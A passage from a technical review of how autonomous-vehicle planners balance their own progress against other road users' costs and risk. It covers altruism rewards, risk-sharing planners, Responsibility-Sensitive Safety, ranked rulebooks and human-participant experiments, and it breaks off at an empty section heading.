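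$$R_i = \cos\varphi \cdot r_i + \sin\varphi\,(\sin\theta \cdot R_{\text{AV}} + \cos\theta \cdot R_{\text{HV}})$$

Here *r_i* is the car's own reward, *R*_AV is the reward of other automated cars, and *R*_HV is the reward of human-driven vehicles. Toghi and colleagues call concern for the automated cars cooperation and concern for human drivers sympathy. A human driver's contribution shrinks as their distance from the car grows.

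In the experiment, a vehicle had to join a motorway where automated and human-driven cars were travelling close together. No single car could make enough room, so the automated cars had to work together. After 15,000 training episodes, Toghi and colleagues tested the cars in 2,000 new ones with more varied starting conditions. Compared with egoistic cars, the altruistic ones enabled more successful merges and improved traffic flow and safety. The best angle was between completely selfish and completely altruistic.

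Related work has similar findings. *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (2021) finds that the level of altruism affects both traffic flow and safety. *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021) reports fewer crashes with altruistic cars than with egoistic ones.

The test favours altruism in some respects. Toghi and colleagues chose a scene that cannot go well without cooperation, and they added a reward for a successful merge. The simulated people followed the IDM, which always yields, so the results provide little evidence about drivers who would resist. One of the paper's illustrations also shows two altruistic cars slowing a human driver down so that another can reach an exit. As with the car that backed up, obstructing one person can benefit someone else.

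It is also unclear how often automated cars need an altruistic reward to serve the common good. *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (2025) explores whether cars trained with a simple reward can benefit mixed traffic as a whole. A selfish reward may be enough where drivers' interests coincide, as they do in avoiding a crash, but it is less likely to be enough in a tight merge that inconveniences one driver more than it helps the other.

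### Sharing out risk

A planner can weigh how its choices distribute the risk of injury, rather than the inconvenience they cause. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) calculate a risk for every road user under each path the car might take. The risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. They fitted the harm estimate to US crash records. It depends on the speeds and masses involved, the angle and place of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. They deliberately left out age and gender.

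The risk part of the cost function combines four principles:

- Overall risk: the average risk across all road users.
- Equality: the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- Priority for the worst-off: the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely.
- Responsibility: a discount on the risk of people who helped create the danger.

A fifth principle caps the acceptable risk, and the car may exceed the cap only if it has no other option.

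Geisslinger and colleagues ran this planner through 2,000 simulated scenes, alongside a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They weighted all the principles equally, except responsibility, which they left out because the other road users could not react. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less risk under the ethical one. The difference in harm from the simulated crashes was less clear, and harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to imprecise risk estimates and partly to the small number of crashes.

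If the terms have equal weights, the planner can choose a path that is more dangerous for the passenger and no safer for a cyclist. Suppose one path exposes the car's passenger to a risk of 1 and the cyclist to a risk of 5, in arbitrary units. The average is 3 and the difference is 4, for a total of 7. A second path exposes both to a risk of 5, so the average is 5, the difference is 0 and the total is 5. If possible harm, comfort and progress are the same on both paths, the planner chooses the second because its total is lower. A low enough weight on equality would prevent this, but the published method does not specify the weights.

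In their published reply, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticise how the planner uses ethical principles. Critics argue that some principles are out of context and may directly oppose one another, according to the summary of the debate by Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*.

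Tolksdorf and colleagues add the criticism that the planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. The planner may correctly calculate that the car can safely overtake through another driver's blind spot and move in ahead, but that driver has no warning of the manoeuvre. They therefore calculate each risk twice, once with the car's uncertainty about the other road user and once with that person's likely uncertainty about the car. An egoistic planner minimises the first risk, an altruistic planner minimises the second, and a collective planner minimises the average of the two.

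They compared the three in 683 scenes of junctions, merges and motorway driving. With the collective planner, the risk score of each of the other road users was 8.4% to 22.3% lower than with the egoistic one, while the car's own rose by 7.5% to 8.7%. These percentages are measured from different baselines, so they do not directly show how much risk moved from one party to the other. At T-junctions, the egoistic car tended to turn in front of approaching traffic, while the collective car tended to wait. The collective car covered at most about 1% less distance there.

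The altruistic planner did worst on overall risk. It put the car in considerably more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did. This fits the finding of Toghi and colleagues that the best setting lies between selfish and selfless.

The collective car counted other people's risk but did not always hold back. In one merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the simulated drivers had a good idea of what it would do, and slowed down to use a larger gap further back when they were less certain. Tolksdorf and colleagues regard this as suitably assertive driving. But they set the drivers' uncertainty by hand, the other vehicles could not react, and the risk score would count forced braking only if it came with a higher risk of collision.

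Fewer experiments use real vehicles. *Courtesy Behavior for Highly Automated Vehicles on Highway Interchanges* (2018) describes a planner that adjusts its driving to help vehicles join from a ramp. It considers the expected value of the possible outcomes, not just the most likely one. In simulation and road tests, this approach improved comfort across the surrounding traffic and reduced critical situations. Helping another vehicle merge conflicts less with the car's own objectives than giving up a gap it could use itself.

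### Whose costs to count

A courtesy term for one driver ignores everyone else, and counting more people does not always make the car more hesitant. In the merging example, a car with a λ of 2 waits. If waiting also imposes a cost of 1 on each of two drivers behind the car, weighting those costs by λ raises the total cost of waiting from 5 to 9. Merging into the larger gap still has a total cost of 7, so the car now does that instead.

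*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) adds a penalty to the reward each automated car uses to choose its route, based on the extra travel time the car causes all other vehicles. It measures this time by rerunning the simulation without that car, which applies the absent-car reference to a whole road network. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) combines a similar measure with SVO, using an angle to weigh a vehicle's own delay against the delay that one more vehicle like it adds to the whole system.

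Researchers can rerun a simulation with one car removed, but a planner on the road has to estimate everyone's costs several times a second. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, notes that adding up costs across vehicles takes more computation and requires the vehicles to communicate or coordinate. Counting only the nearest vehicles would reduce the computation, but could leave out the queue behind them.

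Designers must also choose whether to sum or average the risk to road users. Geisslinger and colleagues divide the total risk by the number of road users so that the risk term does not grow with that number. They do not divide the penalty for delay. If a path endangers one cyclist, it adds half the cyclist's risk to the average when only the car and the cyclist are present, and a tenth when there are ten road users. In the larger group, the car would therefore accept more danger to the cyclist to save the same amount of time, unless the other principles or the risk cap prevented it.

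### Giving way to whoever pushes hardest

People could learn to take advantage of a considerate car, as in the crosswalk game. A selfish car with a response-aware planner has a similar weakness, because it waits for drivers who seem unlikely to brake. In *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies*, Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu (2026) trained nine simulated vehicles to maximise a shared total that covered everyone's speed, smoothness and distance from one another. They made some drivers more aggressive by putting more weight on keeping their speed. In three test scenes, with two, three and four aggressive drivers, the merging car let all of them pass before merging.

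Yan and colleagues built the game so that each vehicle's gain from changing its own behaviour equals the change in the total. A self-interested car would therefore have had the same reason to wait, so the result does not show that altruism causes the yielding.

A courtesy term also makes the car give way to drivers who would have braked for it but would have been inconvenienced. With a λ of 0.5, the car waited for the loaded lorry even though it predicted that the lorry would brake. Other drivers could gain priority by behaving as though braking inconvenienced them more than it does.

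Geisslinger and colleagues intend their responsibility discount to deter this kind of abuse. If someone breaks a traffic rule and creates a danger, the planner gives their risk less weight, though never zero. A pedestrian who knew this might be less inclined to run out in front of the car. How large the discount should be for each violation remains open, and Geisslinger and colleagues concede that the car cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life. The discount also deters pedestrians only if they believe the car will protect them less.

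The carrying-on reference is a milder safeguard. A car that keeps a steady speed on a road where it has priority incurs no courtesy cost, even if someone waiting to turn would like it to stop. This safeguard depends on the car having driven properly up to that point.

### The passenger's claim

Passengers pay for the journey and may expect the car to put them first. Geisslinger and colleagues, citing a 2016 study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, point out that passengers have an incentive to choose cars that protect them whatever the harm to others, which encourages manufacturers to build such cars.

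Extending the merging example shows why individual choice is a poor guide here. Suppose each person is once in the merging car and once in the other car. A selfish car cuts in, and a courteous car takes the larger gap. The table gives one person's total cost over the two encounters.

| | Other cars are courteous | Other cars are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Own car is courteous** | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 8 = 11 |
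| **Own car is selfish** | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 8 = 10 |

A selfish car lowers its owner's cost by 1, whatever other people buy, but if everyone buys one, each person's cost is 10 instead of 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Passengers as a group have a reason to accept courteous cars, but no single passenger has a reason to buy one. The argument works only for people who sometimes ride in self-driving cars and sometimes share the road with them as other road users. A cyclist who never rides in one is harmed by selfish cars and gets none of the savings.

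Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus among all road users to determine the weights, but they also call user choice an important requirement. If owners could choose how much weight their cars give to other people's costs, each owner would face the dilemma in the table whenever they chose that setting.

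## Fixed safety limits and ranked rules

Any cost term, however heavy its weight, sets a price that enough progress can pay. The alternative is to forbid some actions whatever they would gain. The planner discards every plan that breaks a fixed limit, then minimises its cost function over the rest:

$$\min_{\text{plan}} C(\text{plan}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{plan} \in \text{allowed plans}$$

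In the merging example, a limit that ruled out cutting in would leave the car to choose between waiting and taking the larger gap, even if its cost function were entirely selfish and the other driver were certain to brake. The checker in *Mosaic* works this way, rejecting any plan it predicts will lead to an at-fault collision. The difficulty is deciding where to set the limit.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

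The best-known proposal is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. It is a mathematical reading of the legal duty of care, the obligation to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. It has five rules:

1. Do not run into the vehicle in front.
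2. Do not pull in front of someone recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

Under the third rule, having priority does not entitle a car to hit another road user. If a vehicle is stuck in a junction after its light has turned red, a car approaching on green must brake for it, provided there is room to stop. RSS still lets a car without priority push into a junction as long as the car with priority can stop in time, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider crucial in dense traffic.

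The first two rules depend on a minimum distance between a rear car and a front car. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car keeps accelerating until its driver or software responds, then brakes less hard than the front car. The rear car needs a gap of at least

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}$$

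where *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* (rho) is the response time and *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. *b_r* is the least braking that the rear car will then apply, and *b_f* is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during its 1-second response time, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car travels 16 metres before it starts braking and 36.1 metres while braking, and the front car travels 14.1 metres while braking. The minimum distance between them is therefore about 38 metres.

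If the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car has the response time to react and must then brake at *b_r* or harder until the gap is safe again. A car that starts at a safe distance and always responds like this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than *b_f* and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves this with theorem-proving software.

RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance, and treats two cars as in danger only when they are too close in both directions. Cars in neighbouring lanes are often too close lengthwise but safe because of the sideways space between them. If one starts to move over and removes that space, it must stop moving sideways. In effect, a car may change lanes only if the driver behind will have at least the minimum distance. The planner checks each nearby vehicle separately and applies the strictest limit, which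 needs little computation even in heavy traffic.

### Timid or pushy

At 15 metres per second, 38 metres is a gap of 2.5 seconds. The IDM driver described earlier has a desired gap of only 23.5 metres at that speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves observe that motorway drivers commonly keep much less than 1.5 seconds. A five-metre car that had to keep 38 metres both ahead and behind would need an 81-metre opening, which it would rarely find in dense traffic unless someone made room.

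Different assumptions give very different distances. In this table, the speed is still 15 metres per second and the acceleration 2 metres per second squared.

| Response time (s) | Rear car's braking (m/s²) | Front car's hardest braking (m/s²) | Minimum distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Unlimited | 52 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 38 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

The first row assumes the front car could stop instantly, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would not allow a normal flow of traffic. The last row might suit a self-driving car that is following someone, since software can respond faster than a person and often brake more effectively. But when the self-driving car cuts in, a person is driving the rear car, and using the last row's values would allow the self-driving car to pull in ten metres ahead of them.

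Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes them as a culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness that developers can adjust to local expectations. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting traffic movements, instead infers acceleration and braking limits from the recorded paths of surrounding vehicles, partly to avoid excessive caution. A planner that used this method to set its merging distance could cut in closest where people are most used to braking hard.

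### When a legal merge makes someone brake

The two merges in the earlier IDM example, both at 10 metres per second, show how much a distance limit can do to prevent aggression. The merge that left 16 metres barely slowed the driver behind, while the one that left 9 metres made them brake much harder.

| RSS assumptions | Minimum distance at 10 m/s | 9-metre merge | 16-metre merge |
|---|---|---|---|
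| 1 s, rear 4, front 8 | 23 m | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 1 s, rear 8, front 8 | 14 m | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 0.5 s, rear 8, front 8 | 7 m | Allowed | Allowed |

Only the middle row distinguishes the two merges, and it does so by chance. The formula tests whether the driver behind could avoid a crash if the merging car suddenly braked, but whether the merge is aggressive depends on what that driver has to do even if the merging car never brakes.

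Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left this gap in the rules deliberately. They considered a stricter reading of the duty of care, under which a car could change lanes only if it disturbed no one else, but rejected it because such a car would block traffic. A selfish planner that obeys RSS will therefore still take the tightest legal gap whenever that saves it time. A courtesy term could make it choose a wider one, and the RSS limit would still apply if the planner underestimated the other driver's costs.

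The guarantee against crashes also depends on its assumptions. If rain halves the braking of both cars in the 38-metre case, the minimum distance rises to 60 metres, so keeping 38 metres is no longer safe. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) compares an icy hill with flat, dry pavement and argues that using a single minimum distance based on the worst case would produce a car that few people would want to use. It proposes dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets and proving safety for each. According to *VLM-CASE* (2026), calibration studies have found that parameter values matching average human driving may be too lax in bad conditions and too cautious in ordinary ones.

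RSS also assumes that the car has detected the other vehicle. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that nothing guarantees a car will keep its distance from a vehicle its sensors have missed.

Even when every assumption about the car itself holds, RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause a crash. A car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop the cars around it from steering into it. Under RSS, whoever failed to respond as the rules require is responsible for a crash, so the values chosen for the rules also affect who gets the blame. Suppose a car merges ten metres ahead of another driver, on the assumption that the driver will respond within half a second, and then has to brake hard. If the driver takes one second to respond and hits the car, the driver is responsible under RSS.

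### Ranking rules instead of weighing them

Fixed limits give no guidance when every available plan breaks one of them. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, offer a method that always produces a least bad option. They developed it for the test cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by Aptiv. A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by priority. Each rule scores how badly a plan violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, so that if a car has to speed, it does so as briefly as possible.

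In the simplest rulebook, every rule has its own rank. The planner compares plans on the highest-ranked rule first and moves to the next rule only to break a tie. No amount of progress can therefore make up for a worse violation of a higher-ranked rule.

Suppose a car can either merge now, 2 metres closer to the driver behind than the minimum distance allows, or wait for a proper gap. A weighted sum with a penalty of 3 for each metre and 1 for each second of delay favours merging if the wait would be longer than 6 seconds. A ranking that puts distance above delay favours waiting, however long it takes.

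| | Metres too close | Delay (s) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge at once | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait, in light traffic | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait, in heavy traffic | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A car using the weighted sum waits in light traffic but pushes in when traffic is heavy, while a car using the ranking waits in both. Raising the penalty to 30 per metre would make the weighted-sum car wait for up to a minute, but it would still push in if the delay were longer.

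Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, explain that weights can reproduce a ranking only under special conditions. They instead score each violation on a scale with a limited number of steps and join the scores into a single number, with the most important rule first. In decimal, a plan that scores 0 on the first rule and 9 on the second becomes 09, and one that scores 1 and 0 becomes 10. An ordinary optimiser then follows the ranking by looking for the smallest number.

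Strict ranking can give absurd results when a violation is tiny. If merging immediately would put the car one centimetre too close, the car would have to wait, even for ten minutes, unless the planner rounded the centimetre down to zero. Uncertainty makes this worse because almost every movement carries some risk of a collision. A car that ranked the probability of a collision above progress, with no tolerance for tiny risks, would stay parked forever. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the method to uncertain outcomes.

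Rulebooks do not have to rank every pair of rules. In the general definition, plan A is at least as good as plan B if, for every rule that A violates more than B does, A violates some higher-ranked rule less. Sometimes neither plan is at least as good as the other, which leaves the choice to the developer. Rules can also share a rank, and Censi and colleagues allow developers to combine such rules with weights. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes the ordinary weighted sum as the case where all rules have equal rank.

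Censi and colleagues tried different rule orders on a Renault Zoe. To pass a stationary vehicle, the car planned to cross the lane line and leave enough room when the clearance rule ranked first, but to squeeze past within its lane when lane keeping ranked first.

In another test, they made two vehicles appear to the planner about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, when the car was travelling too fast to stop. With a single rule against collisions, the planner chose to swerve into the oncoming lane, where the car had more distance to brake and the impact would be slower. When they ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those caused by others, it chose to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way, even though the impact would be faster.

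One of the rules could be to minimize the braking that the car forces on others, but no rank suits this rule well. If it ranks above progress, the car will wait indefinitely to avoid making someone brake lightly. If it ranks below progress, it matters only between equally fast plans, so the car will cut in to save a tenth of a second. Giving the two rules the same rank means choosing a weight, as with a courtesy term. A workable compromise might be to rank avoiding hard forced braking above progress and to weigh mild forced braking against progress.

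NuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They regard the ranking as settled only in putting human safety first, and argue that public debate and regulation, not engineers, should decide how to rank the rules on safety and liability. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark built on rulebooks, includes a group of rules for making the car more predictable to the people around it. It also lets the ranking change with the situation, so that for an ambulance on duty, making progress can rank above staying on its own side of the road.

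### A test of ranked planning

Comparing plans rule by rule can take too long for a car that replans ten times a second, so some planners only approximate a ranking. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes one such planner, from a team mostly at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. It sorts nine kinds of rule into four tiers, which from the top are safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency, and gives each tier a far heavier penalty than the one below. The planner typically took 28 milliseconds to find a plan and recorded how far it had broken each rule, so that engineers could check its choices afterwards.

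The team ran the planner in 150 simulated scenes built from Waymo recordings. Its average compliance with 16 safety and regulatory rules was practically the same as that of the recorded human drivers, at 0.04 percentage points lower. However, compliance fell by 2.3 points for the speed limit and by 2.9 points for the rule against driving on impassable surfaces, mostly in scenes where the planner's path differed most from the human one.

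These results concern the car's own conduct, and none of the nine kinds of rule covers forcing another driver to brake. The rule for keeping a time gap to other vehicles is in the lowest tier, below ride comfort. Hajieghrary and colleagues say that a large enough benefit in a lower tier can outweigh a violation in a higher one, and even the rule against collisions is a heavy penalty that the planner can in principle override.

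### Products and standards

Mobileye says it bases its cars' driving policy on RSS. In June 2026 it described a second safeguard, an independent "Guardian" layer that checks every driving decision. According to Mobileye's *AV Safety*, the German testing company TÜV SÜD certified Mobileye's safety approach for Level 4 in May 2026. A Level 4 car drives itself within set conditions without a human on standby.

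Mobility Engineering's *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year* reports that Volkswagen's self-driving ID. Buzz van uses Mobileye's RSS-based policy. More than 100 of the vans have taken part in pilot programmes in the United States and Europe, according to TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla*. The values Mobileye has chosen for other drivers' reactions and braking affect how closely the vans may cut in.

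IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in a given set of scenarios. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, covers how to find and check values for these assumptions. IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Working Group May 2026 Status Report* (2026) announces an amendment that adds scenarios and types of road user. The report names eight companies with votes in the group, including Aurora, Nvidia, Waymo and Zoox, though membership does not show that a company's cars follow the standard.

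IEEE states that the standard does not cover perception or prediction errors and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A developer could therefore consider every assumption the standard lists and still build a planner that acts on a wrong prediction that the driver in the next lane will brake.

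## Experiments with human participants

Whether a planner can rely on other drivers to brake depends on how people respond when an automated car pushes in, hesitates or stops for them. The 2016 user study by Sadigh and colleagues suggested that a car can influence people as planned. Newer experiments also measure how these interactions affect the participants.

### Partners that follow norms

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer game as a simplified street crossing. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car. Their paths cross, and each player can only speed up, slow down or hold their speed. Both start with 50 points and lose about 17 for every second they spend changing speed. Whoever crosses first gains 50. If they collide, the car's player ends with −100 points and the pedestrian's with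 −150.

Ninety-six adults played 3,456 games against each other. The researchers sorted the games by combined score and looked for what separated the good ones from the bad. They found three regularities:

- **Predictability.** In good games it was clear early on who would go first.
- **Complementary aims.** The two players' SVO angles added up to about 90°, so one pressed ahead while the other gave way.
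- **Advantage.** The player who started closer or faster usually went first. When neither had a head start, the car was more likely to.

They measured predictability with entropy:

$$h = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here the *p_i* are a neural network's estimates of the probabilities that the pedestrian goes first, that the car goes first and that they collide. Entropy is 1.58 when all three outcomes are equally likely, and 0.57 when one has a 90% chance and the others 5% each.

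The team then wrote these regularities into the instructions for a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They compared this norm-following agent with three others based on the same model. A basic agent received only the rules of the game, a predictive agent first predicted what the other player would do in the next second, and a cautious agent was instructed to put avoiding a collision ahead of going first. All four were told to maximise their own score. The language model was too slow to play live, so small networks trained to copy its decisions played instead.

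Twenty-four new participants played 18 games with each agent, believing that they were in the same set-up as the earlier players. The published ratios imply roughly these average scores:

| Person's partner | Partner's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 21 | 10 |
| Predictive agent | 48 | 32 |
| Cautious agent | 47 | 60 |
| Norm-following agent | 52 | 68 |
| Another person | 42 | 42 |

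Both people and the agent did best when the agent followed norms. The basic agent's poor result is weak evidence about selfish driving, however, because that agent was more inert than aggressive. In recorded situations where people held their speed a third of the time, the basic version of the model did so two-thirds of the time.

The predictive agent looks more like the selfish planner with better forecasts. It scored more than people usually did, while its human partners scored about a quarter less than they would have with another person. But it predicted only where the other player was going, not how they would react to each of its options. The forecasting step also barely changed the language model's choices in recorded situations, so the cause of the gap is unclear. A few collisions could account for much of it, since each one leaves the pair with −250 points.

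Yang, Liu and colleagues also trained two agents by reinforcement learning, but these played only against other programs. The agent trained on the task reward alone earned a fairly high score for itself and a notably lower combined score. By the end of training, its estimated chance of a collision was about 15%, against 5% for the other agent, which got extra rewards for following the norms. The second agent's reward also included the other player's expected score and doubled the weight on collision risk, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the norms from that of an ordinary social cost term.

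One of the norms is also questionable as a guide for real cars. The norm-following agent was told to be more assertive when it played the car, because the car loses less in a collision. People may well behave this way, but a real car that copied them would give priority to whoever is less likely to get hurt. The sample of behaviour is also biased, because the researchers paid the original 96 players by rank, which gave each player some reason to want the others to do badly.

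### Turn-taking with partial automation

Automation can also change how people treat each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (2023), Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis had 150 pairs of people drive small robot cars over the internet. Each pair's cars faced each other on a single-lane road, and a car that left the road to let the other pass slowed by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds, with a bonus of up to $1.50 a round for reaching the far end quickly.

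Some pairs drove manually, while others had automatic emergency braking, automatic emergency steering that swerved at the last moment, or both. Half the pairs in the main experiment could also send the messages "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table gives the share of rounds in which players were taking turns giving way.

| Assistance | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
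| Braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic steering changed the players' incentives. Suppose driving straight through is worth *b* and swerving costs *c*. Under manual control, two players who both go straight crash and get nothing, so each should swerve if the other won't. With automatic steering, two players who both go straight each get *b* − *c\**, where *c\** is the cost of the automatic swerve. If *c\** is no larger than *c*, going straight is at least as good as swerving, whatever the other player does. The predicted braking in the merging example has the same effect.

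Incentives do not fully explain the players' behaviour. With both kinds of assistance, players rarely took turns, although doing so would have paid best because the automatic manoeuvre cost more than a voluntary swerve. In a supplementary test, Shirado and colleagues switched the steering assistance off halfway through, and players did not give way significantly more often afterwards. That test had only 15 pairs and five remaining rounds, too few to show a lasting change in habits.

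Despite the loss of turn-taking, players with automatic steering crashed less, arrived 2.5 seconds sooner on average and earned about 12 cents more per round than manual drivers. The experiment differs from a robotaxi meeting a stranger in that both players had the same assistance, knew this, and met the same partner ten times.

### Cars that always give way

The crosswalk game predicts that people will take advantage of a car that always yields. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee et al., 2019) tested this with an online game in which a person and an automated car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer had the right of way. Players earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took.

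Eighteen people faced a cautious car that backed off a bridge whenever they drove onto it. Sixteen of them forced it back or blocked it at least once, and all 16 did so again. Another 37 people faced a car that retaliated in the next round by honking and blocking the bridge for 18 seconds. Of the 31 who forced this car back or blocked it, 17 did so again. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.0016).

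Retaliation seems to work when the car meets the same person again and can recognise them, which is unusual in traffic. Retaliation also meets the definition of aggressive behaviour, since the car deliberately delays someone. The study cannot fully separate the effect of the delay from that of the horn. Cooper and colleagues also calculated that a car designed to maximise only its own payoff, on the assumption that the person would respond as well as they could, should cross first every time, whoever had the right of way.

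A virtual-reality experiment gives a less hostile picture of how people treat a yielding car. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, had 50 New York drivers meet three automated cars at a four-way intersection with yield signs. One car always yielded, one never did, and one responded to the other driver using a model trained on human driving. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, later published counts of who crossed first. Leaving out the layout with no clear right of way, the person went first in these shares of trials:

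| Automated car | Car had right of way | Person had right of way |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 54 of 75 (72%) | 61 of 75 (81%) |
| Responds like a human | 34 of 75 (45%) | 52 of 75 (69%) |
| Never yields | 3 of 71 (4%) | 4 of 74 (5%) |

People usually went ahead of the car that always yielded, even when the car had priority, though they let it go first in more than a quarter of those trials. Going ahead was not necessarily exploitation, because a driver who sees another car wait may take it as an invitation. The car that never yielded took the right of way from people in 70 of 74 trials. The human-like car did so in 23 of 75, so learning from human drivers did not make it always follow the legal order.

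Drivers reported significantly better experiences with the responsive car than with the two inflexible ones. However, the set-up exaggerates conflict, because each automated car matched the participant's speed so that both arrived at about the same time. The participants were also young, with an average age of 27.5.

Evidence from physical cars suggests that people exploit automated cars to some extent. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a field experiment by Soni and colleagues in which people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when interacting with an automated car. Soni and colleagues attributed this to people exploiting the car's defensive driving.

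### How passengers want to be driven

If passengers wanted aggressive cars, companies would have a commercial reason to build them. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang et al., 2018) tested the common assumption that people want a car to copy their own driving style. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a later session, they were passengers on parts of the same route while the car drove in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers did not tell them that one of the styles was their own.

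On average, the students preferred a style significantly more defensive than their own (*p* = 0.012), although the difference was clear in only two of the four driving tasks. In each task, between 80% and 93% of them chose the style they believed was closest to their own, but about half or more had misidentified it. One student complained that a car left more room than they would have, but the car was replaying that student's own driving.

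The sample was small, at 15 students, and they could choose only among the styles on offer. Later findings are partly consistent with theirs. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a simulator study of how a car positions itself in its lane, most participants preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic, and only some preferred their own style. *MAVERIC* (2023) cites an earlier study in which people trusted a defensive style more. That study used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person controls a supposedly automated system.

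These preferences weaken the idea that passengers will demand aggressive driving, but "defensive" here mostly describes what a passenger notices. Basu and colleagues scored defensiveness on ten features, such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed of turns. Only one, the gap left when merging back into a lane, concerned the driver behind. A car could brake gently, keep well back from the vehicle in front and still cut in close ahead of another driver with little effect on its score.

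### The same manoeuvre from both cars

Passengers and people outside the car may disagree about the same manoeuvre, but Basu and colleagues asked only passengers, and Yang, Chang and colleagues asked only drivers of the other car. Scarì and colleagues collected comments from drivers who shared a simulated motorway ramp with automated cars. One driver described the human-driven car as normal and the automated ones as "aggressive, reckless". Another said an automated car didn't seem to know whether to accelerate or stop. Some drivers responded by keeping a larger distance, which would have made it easier for the automated car to go first.

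The crossing game scores both the agent and the person outside the car. The predictive agent scored 48 points and the cautious one 47, so a passenger whose interests matched the agent's score would hardly care which one they rode with. The person outside would care a great deal, since they scored 32 with the predictive agent and 60 with the cautious one. Both sides scored higher with the norm-following agent than with either of these, so the conflict can be avoided in that game. But nobody rode in these cars, and a passenger who was late or disliked waiting might have rated the cautious agent lower than its score suggests.

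People also care about more than their own time. In the robot-car experiment, players were more satisfied with a partner who gave way to them, regardless of how much money they earned.

### Risk without danger

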